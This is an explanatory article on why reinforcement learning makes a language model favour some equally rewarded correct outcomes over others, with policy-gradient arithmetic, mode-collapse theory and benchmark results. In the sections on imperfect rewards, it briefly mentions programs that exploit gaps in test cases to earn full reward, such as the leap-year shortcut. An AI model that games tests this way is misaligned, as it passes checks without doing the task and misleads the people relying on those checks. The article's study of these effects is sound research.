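# Why equally rated training outcomes shape a learned model's behaviour to different degrees

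## What does it mean for two outcomes to be rated equally, and what does a rating do in training?

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Developers of language models use these methods after a model has learned to predict text, for instance to improve its mathematics or code. Two pieces of behaviour with the same score usually gain different amounts of probability from training, and the difference can be large.

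Suppose a coding model has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. In one attempt, it writes the full Gregorian rule, which counts a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. In another, it writes a shorter and very familiar rule that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. The tests use years from 1901 to 2099, where the two rules agree because the only century year is 2000, which is divisible by 400. Both programs pass every test and receive a reward of 1.

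A policy is the model treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. An attempt is one complete run on a task, including all its tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. Its outcome is the end result, here a program that passes or fails, and many attempts can lead to the same outcome. The reward is the number that training assigns to the attempt or its outcome. An update is the change that the algorithm then makes to the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its behaviour.

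The leap-year task is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the term. In RLVR, an automatic checker replaces the learned model of human preferences that earlier methods used to judge answers. In Tulu 3, the reward was 10 for an answer the checker could verify and 0 for any other. Many later setups use 1 and 0.

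This kind of training usually gives different correct solutions the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks with many right answers, including graph colouring, algebra and Python programming. Its checker determines whether an answer is correct and which solution mode it belongs to, where a mode is a class of correct answers that count as the same solution. In the standard training that the paper studies, the mode doesn't affect the reward. For example, one graph problem has six valid colourings, and each earns the same reward no matter how often the model has already produced it.

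### The policy-gradient rule

The basic method for turning a reward into an update is the policy gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic version, called REINFORCE, and showed that its weight changes lie along the gradient of the expected reward. In current notation, after the policy π has produced output y in response to prompt x, the rule is

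Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where Δθ is the change in the parameters.

The learning rate η scales every step by the same factor. It is usually tiny. For example, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, reports a rate of one millionth.

A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, sometimes rescaled. The baseline is the expected reward. If the coding model passes the leap-year tests in 30% of its attempts, a natural baseline is 0.3. A passing program then has an advantage of 0.7, and a failing one has an advantage of −0.3, which pushes its probability down. Some algorithms train a second network, called a value model, to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, works without a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath) and uses the mean and spread of their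 rewards to set each answer's advantage.

The remaining factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the gradient of the log-probability of the output. It has one entry for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that parameter increases. Together, the entries give the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the log-probability of y fastest, and how sensitive it is to such a move. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token contributes to the gradient. The gradient depends on the output, the prompt and the current state of the model, but not on the reward.

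The reward enters one of the three factors that determine an update. DeepSeekMath writes six common training methods in a single form, a coefficient times the gradient of the log-probability, and in the methods that use a reward, it affects the update through the coefficient. Two outputs with the same reward can have the same coefficient and still produce quite different updates because their gradients differ.

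A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that the model has only three possible responses to the leap-year prompt: the general program, with probability 5%; the shortcut, with probability 25%; and a failing program, with probability 70%. Suppose also that each response has one adjustable score, or logit, and that a softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. For this policy the gradient has a simple form. The score of the sampled response rises by 1 minus its probability, and every other score falls by that response's own probability. Leave out the baseline, so that the advantage equals the reward of 1, and set the learning rate to 1, absurdly high by practical standards but convenient for seeing the effect. One update then gives these probabilities:

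| Response | Before | After an update on the general program | After an update on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| General program | 5% | 19% | 5% |
| Shortcut | 25% | 29% | 57% |
| Failing program | 70% | 52% | 38% |

Reward, advantage and learning rate are the same in both cases. An update on the shortcut raises its probability by 32 percentage points, while an update on the general program raises its probability by 14. The update on the general program also raises the shortcut's probability by 4 points, because the failing program loses so much probability that both of the others gain. In a real network the responses share parameters, so an update's effects on other responses depend on how the model computes its answers and are much harder to predict.

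Reward is the number that prompts the update, while reinforcement is the increase in a behaviour's probability that the update causes. The two programs differ in reinforcement. (Older papers blur the terms. Williams's "expected reinforcement" is what most authors now call expected reward, and the survey page *REINFORCE Algorithms* also uses "reinforcement" for the incoming number.) The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* describes the mechanics of basic policy-gradient training. The model acts, the training process then computes how good the actions were, and gradient descent alters the parameters. The reward is never an input to the policy in this sequence.

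In its simplest version, the rule also strengthens useful and useless actions alike. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that the reward attaches to every action that came before it, and the policy moves towards all of them in proportion to the reward. A pointless comment in a passing program gets the same coefficient as the line that solves the problem. Over many attempts the errors should cancel, since pointless comments also appear in failing programs, but any single update is quite noisy.

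### Imitating the outputs that pass

Many developers use a simpler procedure that has no explicit advantage. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) formalizes, the model generates a batch of outputs, the checker discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary loss for imitating text, the negative log-probability of that text. Every remaining example has the same rating, a pass. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats supervised fine-tuning in general (training on example texts) as reinforcement learning with the advantage fixed at 1 for every token. According to DeepSeekMath, an online version of the filtering method "uniformly reinforces" all responses with correct answers.

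That is true of the coefficient but not of the effect. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the imitation loss with respect to the model's token scores as the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the example's token and 0 elsewhere. Training moves the scores against this gradient. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, the upward push on its score is 0.1; if the model gave it 0.01, the push is 0.99. The two leap-year programs may begin with the same tokens, down to the check for division by 4, where the shortcut ends its condition and the general program continues with "and". A model that usually writes the shortcut gives "and" a low probability and the shared tokens before it high ones, so the push is large on "and" and very small on the earlier tokens.

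A policy-gradient update gives a sampled token the same kind of push that imitation training gives a token in a fixed example, but the two methods differ in how often each example comes up. Under the policy gradient, an output with a probability of 1% appears in about one sample out of a hundred. In a fixed set of examples, it appears as often as the file contains it, however likely the model is to produce it. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites imitation as a policy gradient over the model's own samples. This requires a reward of 1 for an exact match with the example and a weight of 1 divided by the output's probability, which is 100 for the 1% output. In this reading, all examples have the same reward, but the unlikely ones dominate because their weights are larger.

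Wu and colleagues then removed the extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. They trained several models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, once with the standard loss and once with the modified one, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The standard loss raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, from 15.92% to 18.01%, while the modified loss raised it to 31.58%. On Olympiad Bench, one of the five, the standard loss lowered the score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while the modified loss raised it to 27.08%. The gap was smaller elsewhere. LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, gained 2.05 points with the standard loss and 3.46 with the modified one. The solutions came from experts and were not filtered samples from the model itself, and Wu and colleagues offer the reinforcement-learning reading only as a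 theoretical interpretation, so the experiment does not prove that the inverse-probability weight is what harms generalisation. It does show that changing only the weights, with the same data and the same rating for every example, can change the result a great deal.

When the examples come from the model's own current samples, their frequencies already follow the policy's preferences, and the extra weight takes another form. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that rejection sampling can follow the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability p, whereas the plain policy gradient follows the gradient of p itself. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts gets a weight of 20 and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2, even though a correct answer receives the same rating on both.

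### What "equally rated" can mean

So far, "the same reward" has meant that the checker returned the same number twice. With an automatic checker, that number stands for the same verdict everywhere. This may not hold for a learned reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that such a model usually learns from pairs of answers to one prompt and that only the difference between their scores matters, so adding a constant to all scores leaves its predictions unchanged. A score of 2.3 for a program and a score of 2.3 for a poem therefore need not indicate the same quality.

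Two attempts can also get the same total reward from different steps. For example, the model might write its program in two stages, with a judge scoring each stage. One attempt scores 1 and then 0, and the other scores 0 and then 1. In the version of GRPO with step rewards that DeepSeekMath describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. If these two attempts make up the whole group, the opening stage has an advantage of 0 in both, while the closing stage has an advantage of −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The update therefore discourages the first attempt's closing stage and encourages the second's.

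Totals may also include penalties unrelated to the task. Implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, commonly subtract a KL penalty at each token for moving away from a reference model. Tulu 3 also gave −10 to any response that reached the length limit without an end marker. Two programs with the same test result can therefore receive different totals.

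Equal advantage is a stricter condition than equal reward. Within one GRPO group, equal rewards give equal advantages. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that all correct answers to a prompt therefore share one advantage, and the objective doesn't specify how the policy should divide probability among them. Across groups, equal rewards can give different advantages. A passing program's reward is 0.875 above the group's mean when one attempt in eight passes, but only 0.125 above it when seven in eight pass, even before GRPO rescales the difference. When two outcomes have the same advantage and learning rate, any remaining difference between their updates must come from the gradient.

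Two outcomes can also be rated equally because the judge cannot detect a real difference between them. The leap-year programs give different answers for 1900 and 2100, but no test includes those years. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as the remaining weakness of automatic checking and gives the example of programs that exploit gaps in the test cases. Outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether an answer is correct, have a similar weakness. Their training labels depend only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that ends in the right number counts as a success. More detailed labels help, but they can also be wrong. According to DeepSeekMath, roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully made data set of step-by-step judgements, are incorrect. The reward is the only information about quality that the update receives, but it does not measure how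 good the output is.

### How large an effect, and where

The most direct measure of how much training shapes a behaviour is how much the behaviour's probability rises in the situation where training rewarded it. That rise can be expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. In the calculation above, the shortcut gained more percentage points than the general program (32 against 14), but the general program's probability grew almost fourfold while the shortcut's little more than doubled. A claim that one of two equally rewarded outcomes "gained more" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is stated.

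Training can also change behaviour in situations it did not include, though how far the change spreads varies. DeepSeekMath used only questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, in its reinforcement learning, with reasoning written out in words, but accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, also rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Tulu 3 reports more mixed results. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three evaluations that the rewards targeted, including a rise from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K. However, the average over all evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

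Two behaviours that are indistinguishable in training can differ in new situations. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. Going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward every time, so even a complete training record could not have shown which of the two the agent had learned. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right.

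Finally, a change may not last. DeepSeekMath provides an example, though from training on text and not from rewards. A model with 1.3 billion parameters initially solved 12.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. After training on 400 billion tokens of code it solved 25.0%, but after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics it was back at 12.2%. On MBPP, a second programming benchmark, its score rose from 13.0% to 40.0% and then fell to 17.0%. Mixing the same amounts of code and mathematics into a single stage instead gave final scores of 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP. How long a gain lasts therefore depends heavily on what the model trains on next, so it can't be measured straight after the update.

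## Why does the more probable of two equally rewarded outcomes gain more?

The leap-year calculation compared one update on each program, as if the policy had written both. In training, a policy writes its more probable program more often, so that program also gets more updates. Ordinary policy-gradient training therefore widens the gap between the probabilities of two outcomes, on average, when both earn the same above-average reward. The amount of widening depends on the algorithm, on chance and on how soon the policy stops making mistakes.

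### The average push on each outcome

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses the simplest setting in which the effect appears. The policy picks one outcome directly from a finite list, with no intermediate steps. Each outcome i has a logit z_i and a softmax probability p_i. Training maximises the expected reward.

By the same rule as in the leap-year calculation, a sample of outcome k with advantage a_k raises the logit of k by a_k × (1 − p_k) and lowers every other logit z_i by a_k × p_i. To find the average push on z_i, weight each possible sample by its probability:

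average push on z_i = p_i a_i − p_i × (p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2 + …) = p_i a_i

The sum in brackets is zero because advantages measured from the mean reward average out to zero. Each logit therefore moves at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, which gives the paper's main theorem:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

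Here t is training time in an idealised process with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. If i and j have the same advantage a, the right-hand side becomes a × (p_i − p_j). When a is positive, the more probable outcome increases its lead over the other.

When the advantage is negative, the more probable of two equally rewarded outcomes loses probability faster, and the ratio between them moves towards 1. This happens, for example, when both outcomes earn half marks but the average attempt earns more. The formula therefore predicts a widening gap only when both outcomes earn more than the policy's current average.

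For a worked example, take two correct outcomes, A and B, and lump all wrong answers together. The mean reward is 0.4.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Correct B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

Both correct outcomes gain probability at first, but A starts with 75% of the total probability on correct outcomes and gets about 85% of the initial gain. The log-ratio of A's probability to the other correct outcome's grows at a rate of 0.12.

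### Each sample of the rarer outcome has a larger effect

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that an unlikely output gets a bigger push. B's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 when the policy samples B, while A's logit rises by only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 when it samples A.

However, B comes up a third as often as A. Its own samples contribute 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.054 to its average push, while A's contribute 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.126. Wrong answers add to the difference, because each one lowers its own logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. This adds 0.072 to A's average push and 0.024 to B's. Sampling either A or B also lowers the other's logit, which reduces each average push by 0.018. The totals are 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B, as shown in the table.

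The likelier outcome gains more because the policy generates its own training data, and so trains on that outcome more often. If the policy instead imitated a fixed file of examples that contained both outcomes equally often, B, the less likely one, would catch up.

### How fast the gap grows

Sinha and colleagues go further and conclude that mode collapse is inevitable and exponential. They argue that once one outcome has a larger product p × a than the rest, the log-ratio of its probability to each of theirs rises linearly, so the ratio itself rises exponentially. The outcome's growing probability then increases its product, which raises its probability further.

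For equally rewarded outcomes, that argument doesn't account for the advantage shrinking during training. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage of every correct outcome equals the current probability of error, ε. As probability moves from the wrong answers to A and B, ε falls and both pushes weaken.

The theorem makes it possible to calculate the balance between the two effects. In the three-outcome case, the log-ratio of A to B grows at the rate ε × (p_1 − p_2), where p_1 and p_2 are their probabilities. Over the same time, log ε falls at the rate ε × [(p_1 + p_2)² + p_1² + p_2²]. Dividing one by the other removes ε and leaves the growth of the log-ratio per unit fall in the log of the error probability:

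(p_1 − p_2) / [(p_1 + p_2)² + p_1² + p_2²]

At the start of the example this is 0.2 / 0.26, or about 0.77. Once A has nearly all the probability, it is close to 0.5. In that late phase, the policy has to cut its errors a hundredfold for the ratio to grow tenfold. Following the equations from the starting point gives this course:

| Wrong | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Training time (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
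| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 9 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 | about 59 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 | about 520 |

The ratio is 24 at time 59, but would have been about 3,600 if it had kept growing exponentially at its initial rate. Late in training it grows roughly with the square root of time. If this idealised training never ended, any initial gap would grow without limit and the policy would eventually collapse. Real training does end, and the policy may still have a usable share of B when it does.

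B's probability climbs to about 12% and then declines, even though every sample of B still has a positive advantage. By then the wrong answers have little probability left to lose, and A's larger push takes probability from B as well. A positive advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that a correct outcome becomes more likely.

Algorithms such as GRPO also divide advantages by the spread of rewards. In this idealised model, dividing all advantages by the same number changes the time column but not the relation between errors and imbalance.

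An outcome can start out more probable because more paths lead to it. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early in training, but with GRPO and an entropy bonus (a term that rewards randomness), nearly 100% of its samples ended at the endpoint with 35 paths. They propose dividing each reward by the estimated frequency of its endpoint, and with this correction the policy kept reaching both.

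The theorem alone does not explain this result, because it gives each outcome a single logit. If each of the 42 paths had its own logit and all began equally likely, every path would get the same update and the ratio between the endpoints would stay at 35 to 7. A policy that decides cell by cell behaves differently because many paths pass through the same cells, so the updates from the 35 paths accumulate on the decisions they share. Language models share parameters far more widely, so the theorem can indicate the direction of the effect in them but is a poor guide to its size.

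### An algorithm that leaves the ratio alone

The abstract of the same paper describes a different law from the one its theorem proves. According to the abstract, the log-ratio between two outcomes changes linearly with the difference between their rewards, so the ratio would not change when the rewards are equal. The abstract also describes collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm.

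The law in the abstract is correct for another method, the natural policy gradient. The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, and this removes the factor p_i from the push. Each logit then moves at the rate a_i, and the log-ratio changes at the rate

a_i − a_j = r_i − r_j

where r is the reward. (To check this for the softmax policy, multiply the vector of advantages by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the logits alters the distribution. The result is the ordinary gradient, p_i a_i.)

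In the example, the pushes become 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.4 for the wrong answers. A remains three times as likely as B, and their probabilities approach 75% and 25% as the errors vanish. But when rewards differ, the natural gradient makes the probability of the higher-rewarded outcome grow exponentially relative to that of the other. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities grows by a factor of e every 10 units of time.

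The two methods maximise the same expected reward from the same starting point, but only the ordinary gradient makes the more probable of two equally rewarded outcomes gain relative to the other. The collapse therefore results from combining that objective with a particular way of taking steps, although the paper's title suggests that expected reward alone is the cause. Language models are trained with the ordinary gradient or adaptive variants of it, so the natural gradient's behaviour on a list of outcomes need not carry over to them.

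### Chance breaks ties and removes rare solutions

If two correct outcomes start with exactly the same probability, the formula gives no drift toward either one. But actual training uses a limited number of samples, which rarely contain both outcomes equally often. Suppose two correct solutions each have a probability of 20%, wrong answers have 60%, and the algorithm draws eight samples. The two solutions appear equally often in only about 22% of such groups. In the rest, one solution gets more updates by chance and is the more probable outcome from then on.

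Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle. A policy samples its more probable solutions more often, and because all correct answers in a group share one advantage, the solution with more samples gets a larger total update. The update widens the gap in probability, so the next group of samples is even more uneven. Eventually the rarer solution stops being sampled. For a group of K samples, Lochab and colleagues calculate that the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to K × advantage × the difference in probability, which is the discrete-step form of Sinha and colleagues' theorem.

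They compare this cycle to Pólya's urn, in which one draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early luck matters in both, but the comparison understates the drift in policy-gradient training, where the expected share of the leading correct solution rises. In the classic urn, the expected share of each colour stays constant, and the shares settle at a random mixture.

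To observe the cycle directly, Lochab and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran each of three starting conditions with five random seeds. When the correct outputs began equally likely, one of them came to dominate in three runs, and each of the other two did so in one run. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 or 4 : 2 : 1, the initially most probable output came to dominate in all five runs for each ratio.

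The total probability of a correct answer stayed high in all these runs, so the collapse would not have been visible from accuracy alone. It was still incomplete after 300 steps. The researchers used entropy, which is highest for an even split, to measure how evenly the policy spread its correct answers. Entropy fell to about 32% of its maximum when training started from the milder imbalance and to about 16% when it started from the stronger one.

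A solution is likely to be missing from a group of K samples if its probability p is well below 1/K. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With groups of eight, the size that Lochab and colleagues use for language models, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 0.8%. When a solution does not appear in a group, the update does not depend on whether it is correct.

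Lochab and colleagues add that the missing solution loses probability whenever the policy shifts towards the solutions it did sample, and they call the loss irreversible. Both claims need some qualification. In this simple policy, the missing solution's logit stays the same, so its probability depends on how the other logits change. If the logit of a common wrong answer falls enough, the missing solution can gain probability, much as the leap-year shortcut did after an update on the general program. The loss can also be reversed, because a solution with a probability of 0.1% will occasionally be sampled, and its logit then gets a large update. But this may take a long time, and the frequent solutions continue to receive updates in the meantime.

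### Why the objective does not settle the matter

Expected reward does not correct the imbalance, although an objective could in principle do so by scoring a policy higher for keeping several solutions. With rewards of 1 and 0, expected reward equals the total probability of correct answers, so a policy scores 1 whether it always gives A, always gives B, or alternates between them. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy confined to correct answers maximizes the objective.

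*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same fact geometrically. The policies with perfect accuracy form a large flat region at the top of the landscape, and nothing in the objective moves a policy from one part of the region to another. When a policy is always right, every outcome earns exactly the mean reward, so all advantages are zero and they no longer change the policy. How such a policy divides its probability among correct outcomes depends on where it began, which algorithm trained it and what it happened to sample.

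Researchers also disagree about which division is best. Lochab and colleagues argue for equal shares. If up to s of m correct solutions became unusable, a policy with equal shares would keep at least 1 − s/m of its probability on working ones, and no other policy can guarantee as much. Dymetman instead treats the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, as the natural standard. He removes the wrong answers from its distribution and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions. Of all the policies that are always right, this filtered model is the closest to the base model. In the running example, equal shares would give A and B 50% each, while the filtered model gives them 75% and 25%. Without a penalty, training makes the policy drift away from both divisions.

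### What a KL penalty changes

Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a preference among correct policies. The penalty is a coefficient β times the average of log(p_i / q_i), where q_i is the probability of outcome i under the reference model, usually the model before training. The gradient keeps its earlier form, except that each outcome now has an adjusted reward:

r_i − β log(p_i / q_i)

An outcome that has grown relative to the reference model loses some of its reward, and one that has shrunk gains some. Training comes to rest at the optimum when all adjusted rewards are equal, which happens when

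p_i is proportional to q_i × exp(r_i / β)

If two outcomes have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at the optimum, equally rewarded samples keep the ratio they had under the reference model. Changing β doesn't affect that ratio, only how much probability remains on worse outcomes.

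The running example shows how much this optimum differs from training without a penalty. The comparison below has both at an error rate of 1%, which the penalised optimum reaches with β = 0.2.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| Ordinary gradient without a penalty | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |
| Optimum with a KL penalty | 74% | 25% | 1% | 3 |

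If the natural policy gradient starts from the reference model and runs without a penalty, then by time t it has multiplied each outcome's probability by exp(r_i × t) and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is exactly the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t, and at t = 5 it matches the bottom row of the table.

GX-Chen and colleagues object partly because the optimum preserves the reference model's ratios between equally rewarded solutions. If the reference model makes one correct solution 1,000 times as likely as another, so does the optimum, whatever the value of β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to show that every action the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, and presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it still allows a solution's probability to be as low as one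 in a million.

GX-Chen and colleagues are also concerned about rewards that are nearly equal. With a weak penalty such as β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities at the optimum by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. The original ratio is preserved only when the rewards are exactly equal, which is common with an automatic checker that has two possible scores but rare with a learned reward model.

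### Training may not reach the optimum

A formula for the optimum doesn't show that training reaches it. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) attribute the narrowing in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimisation, since its penalised optimum is neutral between equally correct answers. In a small test with 100 actions, two separate blocks of 25 earned the same reward, and GRPO kept both in use for every positive β they tried.

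Self-distillation, their main subject, lacks this neutrality even at the optimum. In this method, a copy of the model receives a correct sample and supplies the training signal for each token of a new attempt. Most correct samples are common answers, and the copy favours attempts that resemble the sample it received. In the same test, the policy collapsed onto whichever rewarded block the base model made slightly more probable, whatever the value of β.

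Dymetman reports a case in which penalised reinforcement learning also collapsed. His toy model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. Even when the policy was flexible enough to represent the filtered model, gradient ascent with a small β ended with almost all the probability on a single sequence. Sampling noise did not cause the collapse, because he calculated all gradients exactly. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

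The adjusted reward suggests why the penalty is slow to correct the imbalance. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the penalty has no effect at first and the more probable correct outcome gains more. With a small β, the adjustment stays small until the imbalance is large. By then the other outcome has little probability, and the ordinary gradient scales its update by that probability, so the penalty raises it only slowly.

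Dymetman's main experiment used a more restricted policy, whose choice of the third token could depend only on the second. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, whereas the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on just one of the three. He attributes this collapse chiefly to the restricted policy's inability to represent the filtered model.

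The restriction explains only part of this loss. A restricted policy that is always correct can produce at most three sequences, because each middle token determines the last token and therefore the only correct first token. To keep more sequences, the policy would have to make errors, and its closest match to the filtered model by one standard measure is correct only 39% of the time. However, the restriction does not force the policy from three sequences down to one. A policy that picks a first token and copies it twice is always correct and can keep all three sequences in the reference model's proportions. It also stays closer to the reference model than a policy with a single sequence, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. The drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took, as it did in the flexible policy.

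## Do trained language models concentrate on a few of their equally correct answers?

The collapses described so far happened in small policies whose probabilities researchers could calculate or closely track. In a language model, it is harder even to tell whether two correct answers are different solutions, because two programs may differ only in a variable name and programs with almost the same text may compute different things.

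ModeBench, the benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built, avoids this problem by using tasks whose checker can identify the solution mode as well as correctness. It has five domains:

| Domain | Task | What distinguishes two correct answers | Average number of known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that connected points differ | The colours chosen | 6 |
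| Countdown | Combine three given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that finds a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors it returns | 229 |
| Algebra | Solve a linear equation with steps from a menu | The intermediate equations | 5 |
| Meal planning | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

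The benchmark measures diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same prompt belong to different modes. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the modes' shares of the correct answers, then

diversity = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

This diversity measure is 0 for a model that always gives the same solution, 0.5 for an even split between two solutions and 0.8 for an even split among five. Counting the distinct correct answers in a batch would be simpler, but the count also depends on accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce different answers. In the earlier example of ordinary policy-gradient training, correct outcomes A and B start with 75% and 25% of the probability assigned to correct outcomes, so diversity is 0.375. By the time errors have fallen to 1%, diversity is about 0.08.

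### Diversity before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three open models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 384 prompts in each domain and tested them on 128 others. They used GRPO and two relatives. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the spread, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward, so correct answers count for more when they are rare. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. Before training, this model solved 73 of the 128 Python prompts in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

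These averages include only prompts with at least two correct answers, and training changes which prompts qualify. Newly solved prompts whose correct answers vary little could therefore lower the average even if nothing changed on the old prompts. The researchers ruled this out for graph colouring and meal planning by drawing 64 new answers per prompt and comparing only prompts that qualified both before and after training. Dr. GRPO reduced diversity in all 30 runs, which covered three models, both domains and five random seeds.

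Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the average number of extra solutions beyond the first correct one in a batch of eight answers fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the larger two. The smallest model was an extreme case in Python. Before training, its batches of eight contained 7.99 different texts on average, but by the end of Dr. GRPO training they contained exactly one in all five runs. Only 1.5% of its training groups mixed right and wrong answers, and the other groups produced no update because every advantage was zero. This policy had stopped varying its wrong answers as well as its right ones, which is a broader failure than a preference for one correct mode.

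### Concentration in large hosted models

The same benchmark shows strong concentration in much more capable models. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers per prompt from seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average diversity ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, equivalent to an even split over 1.2 to 1.5 solutions.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct answers out of 1,024 at the third of five difficulty levels of graph colouring, but eight draws per prompt contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. About 95% of pairs of correct answers to the same prompt were identical, whereas an even split over the valid colourings would give about 19%. On a sample of 32 problems at this level, even 512 draws per problem found only 1.72 colourings on average. In Python at the same level, 512 draws found, on average, 1.34 of about 355 modes.

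None of these tests compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that this training caused the concentration. Other explanations are plausible. A model that colours a graph by going through the points in order and taking the first colour that fits will reach the same answer every time, even if training never favoured that answer. Switching off explicit reasoning raised the diversity of Grok 4.3 from 0.15 to 0.36 and that of Kimi K3 from 0.29 to 0.43, but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.23 to 0.15. The wording of the prompt also matters. Removing hints about how to solve the algebra problems led GPT-5.6 Sol to produce almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers.

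### One attempt or many

Before ModeBench, most of the evidence came from tests that give a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) started a debate by reporting that reinforcement learning improves pass@1, but that the base model can overtake the trained one when both get many attempts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reported a related bias in theorem proving, where GRPO mainly strengthened proofs that were already likely and did little to strengthen rare correct ones.

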